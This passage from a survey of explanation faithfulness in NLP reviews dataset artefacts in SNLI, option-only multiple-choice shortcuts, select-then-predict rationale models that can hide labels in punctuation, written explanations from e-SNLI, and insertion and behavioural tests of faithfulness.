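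Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026), in *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, ran a similar search on six open models with 8 to 72 billion parameters. The prompt contained a worked example of turning programming requests into logical formulas, and a program deleted parts of the example as long as the models still produced the same formulas for two test inputs. It removed 65.3% of the characters on average, and up to 87.3% for Llama-3.3-70B. The program could delete most of the ordinary prose but not the labels and formulas, so the leftovers still made some sense. By contrast, *Evolving Prompts In-Context* (2025) reports that pruning the examples in a prompt until they look like gibberish can even improve a model's performance.

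*CAVEWOMAN* (Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt, 2026) removed whole classes of words from benchmark questions and tested eight models, including the commercial models GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Accuracy fell sharply at the stricter levels, which kept only nouns and numbers. Input reduction might still find one-word leftovers for these models, because it searches for deletions that leave the model's answer unchanged. DrQA had to mark some stretch of the paragraph as its answer, but a chat model that receives the question "did" can ask what the user meant.

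## Dataset artefacts that make a fragment sufficient, from 2018

Input reduction cut the SNLI sentence "a man is sleeping" to "sleeping", and BiMPM still labelled the pair a contradiction. This may be due to overconfidence or to the dataset. When "sleeping" appears in the second sentence of an SNLI pair, the label is usually "contradiction", whatever the first sentence describes, so a model could learn to predict that label from the word alone. Researchers use the term "annotation artefacts" for patterns like this that a dataset's writers create by accident.

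### How crowd workers wrote SNLI

*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta et al., 2018) traced the patterns to the way SNLI was made. Crowd workers saw a photo caption (the premise) and wrote three sentences about it (the hypotheses). One had to be definitely true given the caption, one possibly true and one definitely false. These became the entailment, neutral and contradiction examples.

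People who write many such sentences find shortcuts, some of which the instructions may have suggested. For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", the sample answers were "There are animals outdoors", "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" and "The pets are sitting on a couch". "Animal" and "outdoors" turned out to be among the five words most typical of entailment.

The team found the typical words by computing the pointwise mutual information of each word and label:

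$$\text{PMI}(\text{word}, \text{label}) = \log \frac{p(\text{word}, \text{label})}{p(\text{word})\,p(\text{label})}.$$

This is zero if the word is equally common under every label, and positive if the word is more common under the given label than overall. The team added 100 to every count to keep very rare words from topping the lists.

| Label | Typical words | Probable recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | outdoors, instrument, animal, least | Replace a detail with something vaguer |
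| Neutral | tall, sad, first, favorite | Add a detail the caption doesn't mention |
| Contradiction | nobody, no, sleeping, cat | Deny the scene, or put everyone to sleep |

"Cat" is probably on the list because so many of the photos showed dogs. The length of a hypothesis was also a clue to its label. Half of the hypotheses with 12 or more tokens were neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer were entailments.

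### Answering without the premise

Gururangan and colleagues measured how much these clues reveal about the label by training fastText, a simple classifier that uses single words and pairs of neighbouring words, on the hypotheses alone. It labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly, compared with 34.3% for always giving the most common label. On MultiNLI, a later collection with more varied premises, it scored 53.9% on genres found in the training data and 52.3% on new genres, compared with about 35% for always giving the most common label.

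Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same kind of test on ten datasets with a recurrent network. The network beat the most common label on six:

| Dataset | Most common label (%) | Hypothesis only (%) |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 34.28 | 69.00 |
| SPR | 65.44 | 86.57 |
| MultiNLI (development set) | 35.45 | 55.52 |
| SciTail | 60.04 | 66.56 |
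| JOCI | 57.26 | 62.61 |
| FN+ | 57.48 | 61.11 |

The other four datasets showed no gain. The relative gains were largest on SNLI and MultiNLI, the only datasets for which crowd workers wrote the hypotheses.

Poliak and colleagues also calculated how often hypotheses containing a given word have a given label, $p(l \mid w) = \text{count}(w, l)/\text{count}(w)$. In SNLI, all 52 hypotheses with "Nobody" were contradictions, as were 88% of the 108 with "sleeping". In FN+, which a program built by swapping words, the clue was whether the hypothesis was grammatical. Of 50 hypotheses that the network correctly marked as entailed, 88% were grammatical, compared with 20% of 50 that it correctly marked as not entailed.

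SPR's hypotheses include "Experts were sentient" and "The campaign was sentient", and anyone can tell which is true without reading the premise. The network that got them right had learned something about the world. Poliak and colleagues considered this a different kind of bias from a quirk of the writers.

Replacing the crowd workers with language models does not remove the problem. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that classifiers could also label machine-written hypotheses without seeing the premise. Classifiers trained on one language model's hypotheses did much better on other models' hypotheses than on SNLI, so the models' writing may share patterns.

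### Do models that see everything use the clues?

Gururangan and colleagues split the SNLI test set into Easy pairs, which fastText had labelled correctly from the hypothesis, and Hard pairs, which it had not. They then tested three leading models that read both sentences:

| Model | All pairs (%) | Easy (%) | Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention Model | 84.7 | 92.4 | 69.4 |
| Enhanced Sequential Inference Model | 85.8 | 92.6 | 71.3 |
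| Densely Interactive Inference Network | 86.5 | 93.4 | 72.7 |

They concluded that the models rely heavily on artefacts. The drop of more than 20 points supports this, but the models still got about 70% of the Hard pairs right, while fastText scores zero on them by construction. Some of that accuracy may come from subtler clues in the hypothesis, but probably not much, since the stronger network of Poliak and colleagues reached only 69% on SNLI as a whole without the premise.

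A more direct test is to edit the premise and check whether the model's prediction changes. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, took SNLI pairs that simple models had got right, most of them likely to contain artefacts, and rewrote each premise so that a different label became correct. One hypothesis was "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert". The original premise put the girl in a lush green field, which made the hypothesis a contradiction. In the new premise the ox carried her through the Sahara, which made it an entailment.

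A model that used only the hypothesis would have kept its old answer on the 300 edited pairs. RoBERTa, a pre-trained network similar to BERT, averaged 73% accuracy on them, while a simple word-counting classifier got 16%. Srikanth and Rudinger describe RoBERTa's accuracy as consistently above 70%, but it was 42% on pairs changed from neutral to entailment. The "they don't" in their title is also too general. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) covered more tasks and datasets and found that models trained on complete inputs may still rely on such clues, depending on the task and the data.

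### Two explanations for a leftover word

A nonsensical leftover word thus has two possible explanations. If the word predicts the label in the training data, the model may have learned to use it, in which case highlighting the word is faithful and the oddity is in the data. If the word doesn't predict the label, the model has no good reason for its answer and is overconfident about an unfamiliar input.

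Feng and colleagues knew about the artefacts in SNLI but attributed their results mainly to overconfidence. They pointed out that the work on artefacts trains a model without the premise, whereas they trained on complete pairs and deleted words only at test time. But a model trained on complete pairs can learn the same clues, so this difference doesn't rule out artefacts.

One of their own results suggests that the cause lies in the data. They used BiMPM to reduce SNLI inputs, then gave fifty from each of the three classes to the Decomposable Attention Model. It made the same prediction as BiMPM on 81.3% of the 150. A model that gave every fragment the same label would have agreed on about a third. If BiMPM's predictions on fragments were accidents of its own training, a model with a different design probably wouldn't share them. A clue that both models had learned from SNLI would explain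 the agreement well.

Still, the result supports the artefact account less strongly than it first seems to. Feng and colleagues kept the premise, so some fragments allowed a real inference, as when "blue" contradicts a caption about a black shirt. They also gave no agreement rate for random fragments of the same length. The transfer test compared labels, so it provides little evidence about whether the confidence was justified.

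The accounts are compatible, since an artefact can explain which label a model chooses and overconfidence can explain why its confidence is so high. For example, if a model is given "sleeping" with an uninformative premise, a confidence of 0.88 in "contradiction" would match the proportion of SNLI examples with that word that have that label. A confidence of 0.99 would be partly due to the artefact and partly due to overconfidence. If a word appears equally often under all three labels, confidence far above one third in any of them would be overconfidence.

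To test whether artefacts or overconfidence is responsible, researchers could build a version of SNLI in which each common word occurs equally often under every label, train a new model on it and run input reduction again. If artefacts were responsible, the remaining fragments should get longer or the model's confidence in them should fall. If overconfidence was responsible, the new model should be just as confident in equally short fragments. The balancing would need care because, as Gururangan and colleagues warn, removing every contradiction that contains "no" would leave the word mostly in the other two classes and so create a new artefact.

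An easier experiment would keep the leftover word and replace the premise with unrelated ones. If the model still predicts "contradiction" when "sleeping" is paired with a caption about someone in bed, it is relying on the word. If the label changes, the model was comparing the two sentences.

Longpre and colleagues ran the closest published experiment, on question answering. They reasoned that if leftovers come from the quirks of one dataset, they should be of little use to a model trained on another. They reduced questions with a model trained on one dataset and gave the leftovers to models trained on others. On average, the leftovers closed 46.6% of the gap between the models' scores on randomly shortened questions and on complete ones. When copies of a model were trained from different random starting points, their leftovers overlapped by 57.1%, compared with 13.8% for random fragments.

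They concluded that dataset-specific bias did not explain the leftovers. This is reasonable for clues peculiar to one dataset, but the datasets may share other clues, some of them sensible. Apart from the empty string, the most common leftovers on SQuAD were "what", "?", "who", "how" and "when". In any of these datasets, "who" indicates that the answer is a person, and in a short paragraph that may be enough for a model to find it.

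### When a faithful highlight looks wrong

Artefacts make comparing explanations with the words people would choose a poor test of faithfulness, although explanations are often graded this way. Film reviews on IMDB sometimes include a score such as "7/10". *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) reports that earlier studies had shown that BERT sentiment classifiers trained on these reviews largely ignore the rest of the text when there is a score.

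Suppose an invented review reads "Slow start and a weak ending, but I was never bored. 7/10". People asked which words show the reviewer's opinion might mark "never bored". Suppose also that a classifier labels the review "positive", and that its prediction changes to "negative" when the score is changed to 3/10 but not when "never bored" is deleted. A highlight on "7/10" alone would then be faithful, even though it has no overlap with the words people marked. If the explanation highlighted "never bored" instead, it would match the human choice perfectly but mislead a developer about the classifier.

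*Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (2021) uses this case to test attribution methods without asking for human highlights. The experimenters removed or inverted the scores in reviews to confirm that the classifier depended on them. They then counted how often a number from 1 to 10 appeared among the five highest-scoring words. Random scores put one there in 1.7% of reviews. (Later researchers went further and added artificial cues to the training data on purpose.)

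Agreement with human highlights can also overstate how well an explanation reflects the classifier's reasoning. When the caption is about a man adjusting dials, a person would highlight "sleeping" too, but the classifier may have chosen the label only because "sleeping" usually appears with it. The highlight identifies the correct word, but a reader will probably assume that the classifier compared it with the caption.

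### Multiple-choice answers without the question

Large language models can also do better than guessing on multiple-choice tests without seeing the questions. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, gave four open models only the answer options from three benchmarks. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the model beat a baseline that always picks the most frequent answer letter. The largest gain was 33 percentage points, for LLaMA-2 70B on HellaSwag, where people had written the correct endings and a model had written the wrong ones. A difference in style between the correct and wrong endings could be an artefact like those in SNLI.

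The team found no sign that memorised answers explained the results. When the prompt included the question but left the options blank or made them identical, accuracy barely rose above the baseline. The models may also have worked out the missing question. In 43 cases from ARC, a set of school science questions, LLaMA had invented an answerable question and then picked the correct option. The invented question had the same meaning as the real one in 42% of these cases.

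This started a dispute over whether success from the options alone is a flaw. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, argue that it often isn't. All 12 newer models they tested scored well above chance without the question (GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC). They also read 180 written reasoning traces. In some, the model relied on superficial cues, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, it recalled facts, ruled out false options or guessed the question. On ARC, the guessed question matched the original in 83% of cases where the model answered correctly, compared with 9% where it answered wrongly.

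However, a reasoning trace is itself an explanation, and it may be plausible without being faithful. The traces passed several checks. For example, GPT-5 could predict a model's answer from its trace more than 90% of the time. This shows that the trace fits the answer, but a justification made up afterwards would fit it too, so the team treats the traces as soft evidence.

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, take the opposing view that telling right options from wrong ones is a different and easier task than producing an answer, however cleverly a model does it. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right option without seeing the question. It scored 39% on MMLU (chance is 25%), 41% on MMLU-Pro (chance is 10%) and 83% on the two-option version of TruthfulQA. They recommend removing the options and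 checking free-form answers against a reference. But they trained Qwen3-4B to find clues in the options, and they accept that a language model may not use these clues when it also has the question.

Part of the disagreement is about what a test should measure. As a compromise, *BenchMarker* (2026) proposes that an item has a shortcut only if models can answer it from the options alone and infer a question that does not match the real one. Some behaviour that Balepur and colleagues defend, such as picking the one option that states a true fact, would count as a shortcut under this definition.

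A Ukrainian exam for judges shows how hard that line is to draw. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026) studied 11,990 questions from the exam. One asks what a child under 14 may do independently. The correct option is "perform minor everyday transactions", and a wrong one replaces "minor" with "various". Someone who knows the civil code might recognise the genuine wording without seeing the question, which takes legal knowledge but not the ability to apply it to a question.

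Ovcharov removed every item that Claude Haiku 4.5 could reliably answer from the options, leaving 8,128. GPT-5.6 still got 51.5% of these right without the question. Some models beat chance merely by favouring a position, so Ovcharov subtracted the score that this habit would earn. If a model picks position $j$ with frequency $q_j$, and the correct answer is there with frequency $k_j$, then

$$\text{excess} = \text{accuracy without the question} - \sum_j q_j k_j.$$

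Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2%, but it chose A for 92% of the items and its excess was only half a percentage point. The excess was 26.5 points for GPT-5.6 and 24.0 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose runs date from November 2026. Tests for memorised items did not explain the excess. Ovcharov did not test people, so it is unknown whether a lawyer would do as well.

On LEXam, a set of Swiss law questions, GPT-5.6 scored 22.8% without the question, no better than chance. The options refer to statements in the question, as in "i and iii", so they give no clue to the answer by themselves.

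If a model gives the same answer after the question is removed, a deletion-based explanation gives the question a score near zero. The model may still have used the question, just as a classifier can use both words of "superb, brilliant" although either alone would be enough. GPT-5.6 got 95.8% right on a sample of the filtered items when it could see the questions, so it clearly used many of them. For the items it can answer with or without the question, Srikanth and Rudinger's SNLI method could test whether it uses the question. This would mean keeping the options, rewriting the question so that another option becomes correct, and checking whether the model changes its answer.

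## Models that select or write their own rationale, from 2016

With deletion methods, researchers try to establish from the outside which words a finished model used. They have also built models that output a rationale, or reason, with every prediction, either by selecting words from the input or by writing a sentence.

*Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) introduced the design that most work on selected rationales starts from. A network called the generator reads the whole text and selects some of its words. A second network, the encoder, makes the prediction from the selected words alone. Later papers often call these networks the selector and the predictor.

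### How the two networks learn

Nobody tells the selector which words to choose. The training data contains only texts and correct answers, and the two networks learn together by reducing a cost. Let $z_t$ be 1 if the selector keeps the $t$-th word and 0 if it doesn't, let $y$ be the correct answer, and let $\text{enc}(z,x)$ be the predictor's output when it receives only the kept words of the text $x$. The cost is

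$$\lVert \text{enc}(z,x) - y \rVert^2 + \lambda_1 \sum_t z_t + \lambda_2 \sum_t |z_t - z_{t-1}|.$$

The first term is the prediction error. The second penalises each selected word, and the third penalises each switch between selected and unselected words, which favours unbroken phrases. In the main experiments $\lambda_2$ was twice $\lambda_1$, so the penalty for four neighbouring words in the middle of a text was $4\lambda_1 + 2 \times 2\lambda_1 = 8\lambda_1$, compared with $4\lambda_1 + 8 \times 2\lambda_1 = 20\lambda_1$ for four scattered words.

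The selector either keeps a word or drops it, so it can't be trained directly by following the gradient of the loss. Instead, the selector gives each word a probability of being kept, the program samples selections, and training makes those with lower loss more likely. Results can vary a lot from run to run. *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables* (Bastings, Aziz and Titov, 2019) replaced the sampling step with one that works with ordinary gradient training.

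Lei and colleagues tested their model on beer reviews whose writers had rated look, smell and palate separately. For 994 of the reviews, people had marked which aspect each sentence was about. The table gives the percentage of the words the model selected that came from sentences about the right aspect.

| Method | Appearance | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier on words and word pairs | 38.3 | 21.6 | 24.9 |
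| Neural network with attention weights | 80.6 | 88.4 | 65.3 |
| Selector and predictor | 96.3 | 95.1 | 80.2 |

The selector kept 14% of the words for appearance and 7% for each of the other two aspects. In a separate run on all the aspects together, the predictor saw only a few words of each review, and its error was close to that of a network that read whole reviews.

These are good results, but the percentages measure plausibility, meaning agreement with human labels. The measure is also lenient, since even a word like "the" counts as correct if it comes from the right sentence.

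### What the design guarantees

The strongest argument for the design is that the unselected words cannot have influenced the predictor, because it never received them. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) calls this "certification of exclusion". A low leave-one-out score does not guarantee this, as the "superb, brilliant" example showed. The design also avoids input reduction's problem of out-of-distribution inputs, because the predictor is trained on fragments.

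Models with this guarantee are usually less accurate. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) collected results for Lei and colleagues' model on nine datasets. The model's error was 7% to 160% higher than that of a similar network trained on complete texts.

A more serious limitation is that the guarantee covers only the predictor. The selector processes the full input, and its choice of words can itself encode the answer for the predictor.

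### A code made of punctuation

Suppose a selector and a predictor train on short reviews of how beers look, including these two invented ones (lacing is the foam that clings to the glass):

| Review | Label | Selected |
|---|---|---|
| Deep amber, a thick head, lovely lacing. | positive | the full stop |
| Murky yellow, no head, no lacing. | negative | the first comma |

The selector has learned to pass the predictor a full stop when the review is favourable and a comma when it isn't, and the predictor has learned to output "positive" for a full stop and "negative" for a comma. Every prediction is correct, although both reviews contain both marks and neither mark is related to beer.

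This code even gives a lower training loss if the predictions are equally accurate. With $\lambda_2 = 2\lambda_1$, selecting the final full stop adds $3\lambda_1$ to the loss, for one token and one switch. Selecting "thick head, lovely lacing" adds $9\lambda_1$, for five tokens (the comma counts) and two switches.

The exclusion guarantee still holds, since the predictor received only a full stop. But "thick" and "lovely" determined which punctuation mark it received. Replacing both with "no" may well change the prediction, although neither word was in the rationale. A deletion test on the whole system, including the selector, could reveal their influence.

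Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019) named this problem degeneration in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*. They trained Lei and colleagues' model on beer appearance and found that it tended to select colour words, such as "dark-brown/black color" in a review that also praised a "huge tan head" and "thick lacing". Most of the reviews begin with the colour, so they suspected that the selector was using some colours to signal a good rating and others a bad one. The model's accuracy was 76.4%, compared with 82.3% for a network that read the full text. These results suggest degeneration but don't prove it, because drinkers may really prefer some colours.

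Their remedy adds a third network, which predicts the label from the unselected words. The selector is penalized if this network does nearly as well as the predictor. In the invented example, the penalty would be large because the selector left out "no head" and "no lacing".

The team also built a selector that first predicts the label from the full text and then uses this label in choosing words. This makes a code easier to learn, and the results look like one:

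| Model | Accuracy from selected words (%) | Accuracy from unselected words (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Lei and colleagues' design | 81.4 | 74.6 |
| Selector that predicts the label first | 87.0 | 85.8 |
| The same selector with the third network | 85.3 | 73.6 |

The second model's selected words worked almost as well as the full text (87.1%), but the unselected words still contained nearly all the evidence. Adding the third network reduced this problem but did not eliminate it, because the unselected words still allowed better predictions than guessing, which would be right about 50% of the time.

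Jacovi and Goldberg looked for codes by training a separate classifier to predict a system's decision from the positions of the selected words, with the words hidden. On IMDB film reviews, the classifier was right 69% of the time for Lei and colleagues' model, compared with 50% for guessing. As Jacovi and Goldberg point out, this does not prove that the predictor uses the positions. Positions may also predict the decision without any code, for example if complaints tend to come at the end of a review. But nothing in the training prevents the predictor from using them.

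### A sensible selection can mislead too

A reader would at least notice that a comma is a strange reason. Jacovi and Goldberg also describe a case in which the rationale looks reasonable. An invented review reads: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." Suppose the selector has learned to associate "Iran" with bad reviews, and has also learned from human highlights which words people consider good reasons. It could choose "negative" because of "Iran" and send "disappointed" to the predictor. The predictor then answers "negative" from a word that seems to justify the answer, but changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would make the prediction positive.

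They conclude that people take a selection to mean something that the system does not guarantee, an argument that others later applied to deletion methods. They propose predicting from the full text first, then selecting words and checking that the model makes the same prediction from those words alone. The selection is then evidence that supports the decision, much like Carter and colleagues' sufficient input subsets. A code hidden in the selection cannot affect the prediction, because the model has already made it. However, this method cannot guarantee that the unselected words had no effect, since any word in the text may have contributed.

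### Training the two parts separately

Jain, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, kept the guarantee but stopped the two networks from learning together. Their method, FRESH, works as follows:

1. Train a classifier on complete texts.
2. Score every word with this classifier's gradients or attention weights.
3. Keep a fixed share of each text, either the highest-scoring words or the highest-scoring unbroken passage.
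4. Train a new classifier on the kept words only.

The selector gets no feedback from the final classifier, so the two cannot learn a shared code. The table compares the best version of each method by macro F1, which weights every label equally and has a maximum of 1.

| Task | Share of text kept | Full text | Lei and colleagues | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of single sentences (SST) | 20% | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
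| News topics (AGNews) | 20% | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Findings of medical trials (Evidence Inference) | 10% | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Sentiment of long film reviews (Movies) | 30% | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Answers to questions about a passage (MultiRC) | 20% | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

FRESH's scores also varied far less with the random starting point. On SST, the older model scored from 0.47 to 0.84, while FRESH with attention weights scored from 0.80 to 0.82.

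People who read only the passages that FRESH had kept from film reviews judged the sentiment correctly 92% of the time, only modestly better than the 84% for random passages of the same length.

Separate training doesn't fully rule out coded selections. The first classifier has already predicted a label when it scores the words, so its scores may reflect that label, and the final classifier can learn any pattern in what it receives. When Jacovi and Goldberg repeated their test of positions on FRESH, the result on IMDB fell to 54%, close to guessing. On news topics it was 35%, compared with 25% for guessing and 41% for the older model.

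Jain and colleagues acknowledge that FRESH cannot readily explain why it selected a particular rationale, and that they don't clearly understand how the final classifier uses it. The first gap is the bigger problem, because FRESH selects the rationale using the first classifier's gradients or attention weights, which the method does not require to be faithful. Explaining the selection therefore still requires explaining a trained model that read the whole text.

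### Select-then-predict models in 2025 and 2026

Researchers are still developing these models and trying to prevent codes. *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025) studies degeneration in models built on pre-trained networks and lists earlier remedies. *Learn from A Rationalist* (2026) keeps the two-network design and adds knowledge distillation, in which one model learns from another.

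*Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) still repeats the original claim that a classifier that uses only the rationale ensures that the selected words "were responsible for the classification". This is true of the classifier taken by itself, but it would be just as true of the full stop in the beer example.

Liu and colleagues found a real case much like that example. Given a positive review of a beer's appearance, a model of the 2016 type selected only a full stop as its rationale. They acknowledge that they picked this case for effect. They argue that a selector can create a false link between a word and a label even if the dataset contains none, because the predictor receives the word only when the selector passes it on.

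In their main demonstration, they trained a selector to keep about 10% of each review with no reward for accuracy, so its choices were effectively random. A predictor trained on these selections reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews. A predictor trained on full reviews reached about 58% on the same selections, which the team took as proof that the selections contained very little sentiment.

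Both figures are weaker evidence than they appear. The first predictor did much worse on new reviews, so it may have memorised the scraps it was trained on. The second was never trained on scraps, so they were out-of-distribution for it, and the 58% figure may underestimate how much sentiment they contained.

Their remedy is easier to defend. They train an attacker, a network that selects text from a review to make the predictor give the wrong label. In the beer example, it would select the full stop from the unfavourable review, and the predictor would label the review positive. They then train the predictor to give both labels equal probability whenever it receives the attacker's selection, so that the full stop no longer signals a label. In tests on six text datasets, the method selected better rationales than other recent methods and matched or outperformed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small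 chat model.

Liu and colleagues also depart from the usual account of these models' purpose by aiming to find the words that connect a text with its correct label, rather than to explain a particular model's output. A selection can be useful for that purpose, for instance in cleaning a dataset, without faithfully explaining any prediction.

### Reasons in sentences

Selecting words can't show how they relate to each other. If a model highlights "woman" and "person", a reader can't tell whether it has learned that every woman is a person or that every person is a woman. In *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) therefore collected written explanations for SNLI's 570,000 sentence pairs.

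For e-SNLI, crowd workers received each sentence pair with its correct label, highlighted the essential words and wrote an explanation using them. One pair was "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" and "An adult is walking away, empty-handed". The worker explained that the sentences contradict each other because holding a stick requires hands. The team checked a sample of 1,000 explanations and judged 9.6% to be wrong. Sun still used e-SNLI to evaluate explanations in 2026.

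Camburu and colleagues trained networks to write such explanations in two ways. The first network predicts the label and then writes an explanation for it. Its training loss is

$$\alpha L_{\text{label}} + (1-\alpha) L_{\text{explanation}},$$

where $L_{\text{label}}$ penalises wrong labels, $L_{\text{explanation}}$ penalises text that differs from what the workers wrote, and $\alpha$ was 0.6. The second design writes the explanation first, and a separate network predicts the label from the explanation alone.

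| Design | Correct labels (%) | Correct explanations among the correctly labelled (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | 84.0 | |
| Label, then explanation | 84.0 | 34.7 |
| Explanation, then label | 81.7 | 64.3 |

The team graded the explanations by hand on the first 100 test pairs, so those percentages are rough.

In the first design, neither term of the loss compares the explanation with how the network arrived at the label. The network learns to imitate explanations by crowd workers, who knew nothing about the network. It can therefore produce a fluent and correct explanation for a label it reached in another way. About two thirds of the explanations were wrong even though the labels were right, which is further evidence that the label does not depend on a good explanation.

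The second design has the same guarantee as the selectors, because the label network receives only the explanation. It also has the same weakness, because the wording can reveal the label regardless of the content. In e-SNLI, for example, "Just because … doesn't mean …" is a typical form for neutral pairs. One of the team's networks correctly labelled a pair about reading medical manuals and eating a sandwich as a contradiction. Its explanation, that nobody can look at "a medical and a book" at the same time, has the right form for a contradiction but makes no sense.

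Camburu and colleagues hoped that explanations would make it harder to rely on annotation artefacts. A network that saw only the hypothesis got 66 of 100 labels right but wrote about 7 correct explanations. A model therefore needs the premise to write a good explanation, but it could still choose the label from an artefact, such as the word "sleeping", and use the premise only for the explanation.

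### Inserting a word and reading the new explanation

Users can ask large chat models for a written reason, or for a list of the words that mattered, without training the models specially for it. Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, tested an earlier kind of model that learns to explain itself from datasets like e-SNLI. They inserted a word or short phrase into an input and looked for cases where the prediction changed but the new explanation contained none of the inserted words. They counted those explanations as unfaithful.

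In one e-SNLI pair, the premise describes a man in a black suit playing an instrument, and the hypothesis is "A tall person in a suit". The model labelled the pair neutral, and its explanation was that not all men are tall. When the team changed the hypothesis to "A tall person in a blue suit", the label reasonably changed to "contradiction", but the new explanation was "A man is not a tall person", which did not mention the colour.

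The team tested four designs built on T5, a pre-trained network that writes text. Besides e-SNLI, they used CoS-E, a set of common-sense questions with three options, and ComVE, where the model has to pick the sentence that defies common sense. For each input they tried random adjectives and adverbs as well as insertions from a network trained to change the prediction. These are the results for the design with the most failures on each dataset:

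| Dataset | Inputs where an insertion changed the prediction (%) | Share of these with an unfaithful explanation (%) | Unfaithful among all inputs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 67.3 | 55.0 | 37.0 |
| CoS-E | 67.5 | 87.5 | 59.0 |
| ComVE | 61.8 | 84.0 | 51.9 |

The other designs did only somewhat better, with totals of at least 31%, 49% and 43%. None was consistently the most faithful. The program searched for exact words, so it could have missed paraphrases, but a manual check of 800 cases found none.

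A second test turned the explanation into a new input and checked whether the prediction stayed the same. Given "Giraffes have long necks" and "Monkeys have long necks", a model correctly picked the monkey sentence as the absurd one and gave the explanation "Monkeys have short necks." When this explanation replaced the giraffe sentence, the model picked the explanation as absurd. Depending on the design, between 23% and 40% of ComVE explanations failed the test. On e-SNLI, explanations failed for 8% to 10% of all inputs, but the team could build a new input for fewer than half of them.

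The program tried many insertions per input and needed only one failure, so a longer search would have found more failures, and the percentages don't estimate how often explanations are unfaithful in general. An inserted word can also change a prediction indirectly, by altering how the model treats the other words, and a short explanation may leave out one reason while accurately giving another. Atanasova and colleagues acknowledge these points but argue that an explanation should still mention the word whose insertion changed the prediction. This is a fair demand in the blue suit example, but less obviously fair when the insertion is an odd word that happens to disrupt the model.

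*On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) argues that tests like these may measure only whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other, because the process behind a prediction is usually unknown. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) still uses the insertion test, with 20 insertions per input, written by a GPT model to keep the sentences coherent. Passing the test is weak evidence of faithfulness, because a model could pass by copying every unusual word into its explanation.

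## Judging explanations by the model's behaviour, 2019–2020

The insertion test compares an explanation with what the model does when its input changes, without anyone judging whether the explanation looks sensible. Jacovi and Goldberg argued in 2020 that all tests of faithfulness should leave out human judgment in this way. By then several teams had built tests that score explanations by the model's behaviour.

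### The case for leaving people out

Much of Jacovi and Goldberg's advice is about what not to accept as evidence of faithfulness. They reject people's opinions of an explanation because anyone who could tell whether it matched the model would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. They also reject agreement with human answers or highlights, since these reflect what the model should do, and an explanation has to be faithful for wrong predictions too. Their imaginary system of random content words and punctuation marks showed that better decisions by users aren't evidence of faithfulness either. Even if a designer says that a model is interpretable by construction, its explanations need the same tests as any others.

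One concern was that a convincing but unfaithful explanation could leave its reader worse off than no explanation, for example when a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

Their first argument holds for large networks, but it is a little too strong, because people did know which words mattered in the small classifiers on which Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME.

Jacovi and Goldberg also proposed asking how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a particular kind of input, instead of whether it is faithful at all. An explanation is an approximation, so it will always fail on some input. Leave-one-out, for instance, may be good enough for texts where each word adds something of its own but poor for texts that repeat the same information. Jacovi and Goldberg did not develop a scale for measuring degrees of faithfulness, and called for others to do so.

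### Three assumptions and where they fail

Judging an explanation by a model's behaviour requires an assumption about how that behaviour relates to the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg found three such assumptions in the existing tests. They left later work to determine whether the assumptions are valid, and it is easy to construct a counterexample to each.

The model assumption is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. It follows that a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models that make the same predictions. An explanation is also unfaithful if following it would lead to a different prediction from the model's.

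Suppose two simple programs label a review "positive" if it contains any word of praise. One reads from the beginning and the other from the end, and each stops at the first such word it finds. They give every review the same label, but on "superb, brilliant" the first program reads only "superb" and the second reads only "brilliant". An explanation that reported this difference would be accurate, but the model assumption would wrongly count it as unfaithful. No deletion method can reveal which word each program used, because these methods use only a model's outputs and so give both programs the same scores.

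The prediction assumption is that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Similar inputs with similar outputs should therefore get similar explanations. The first program is a counterexample to this too. Changing the review to "brilliant, superb" hardly changes the text or the output, but the program now stops at "brilliant". It is also hard to say which texts are similar, because a single word can reverse the meaning of a sentence.

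A heatmap can be faithful under the linearity assumption, which is that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently. The phrase "not bad" is a counterexample to this assumption. In the invented classifier from the first section, "not" lowers the confidence in "positive" when it stands alone but raises it when added to "bad", so no single score for "not" describes both effects.

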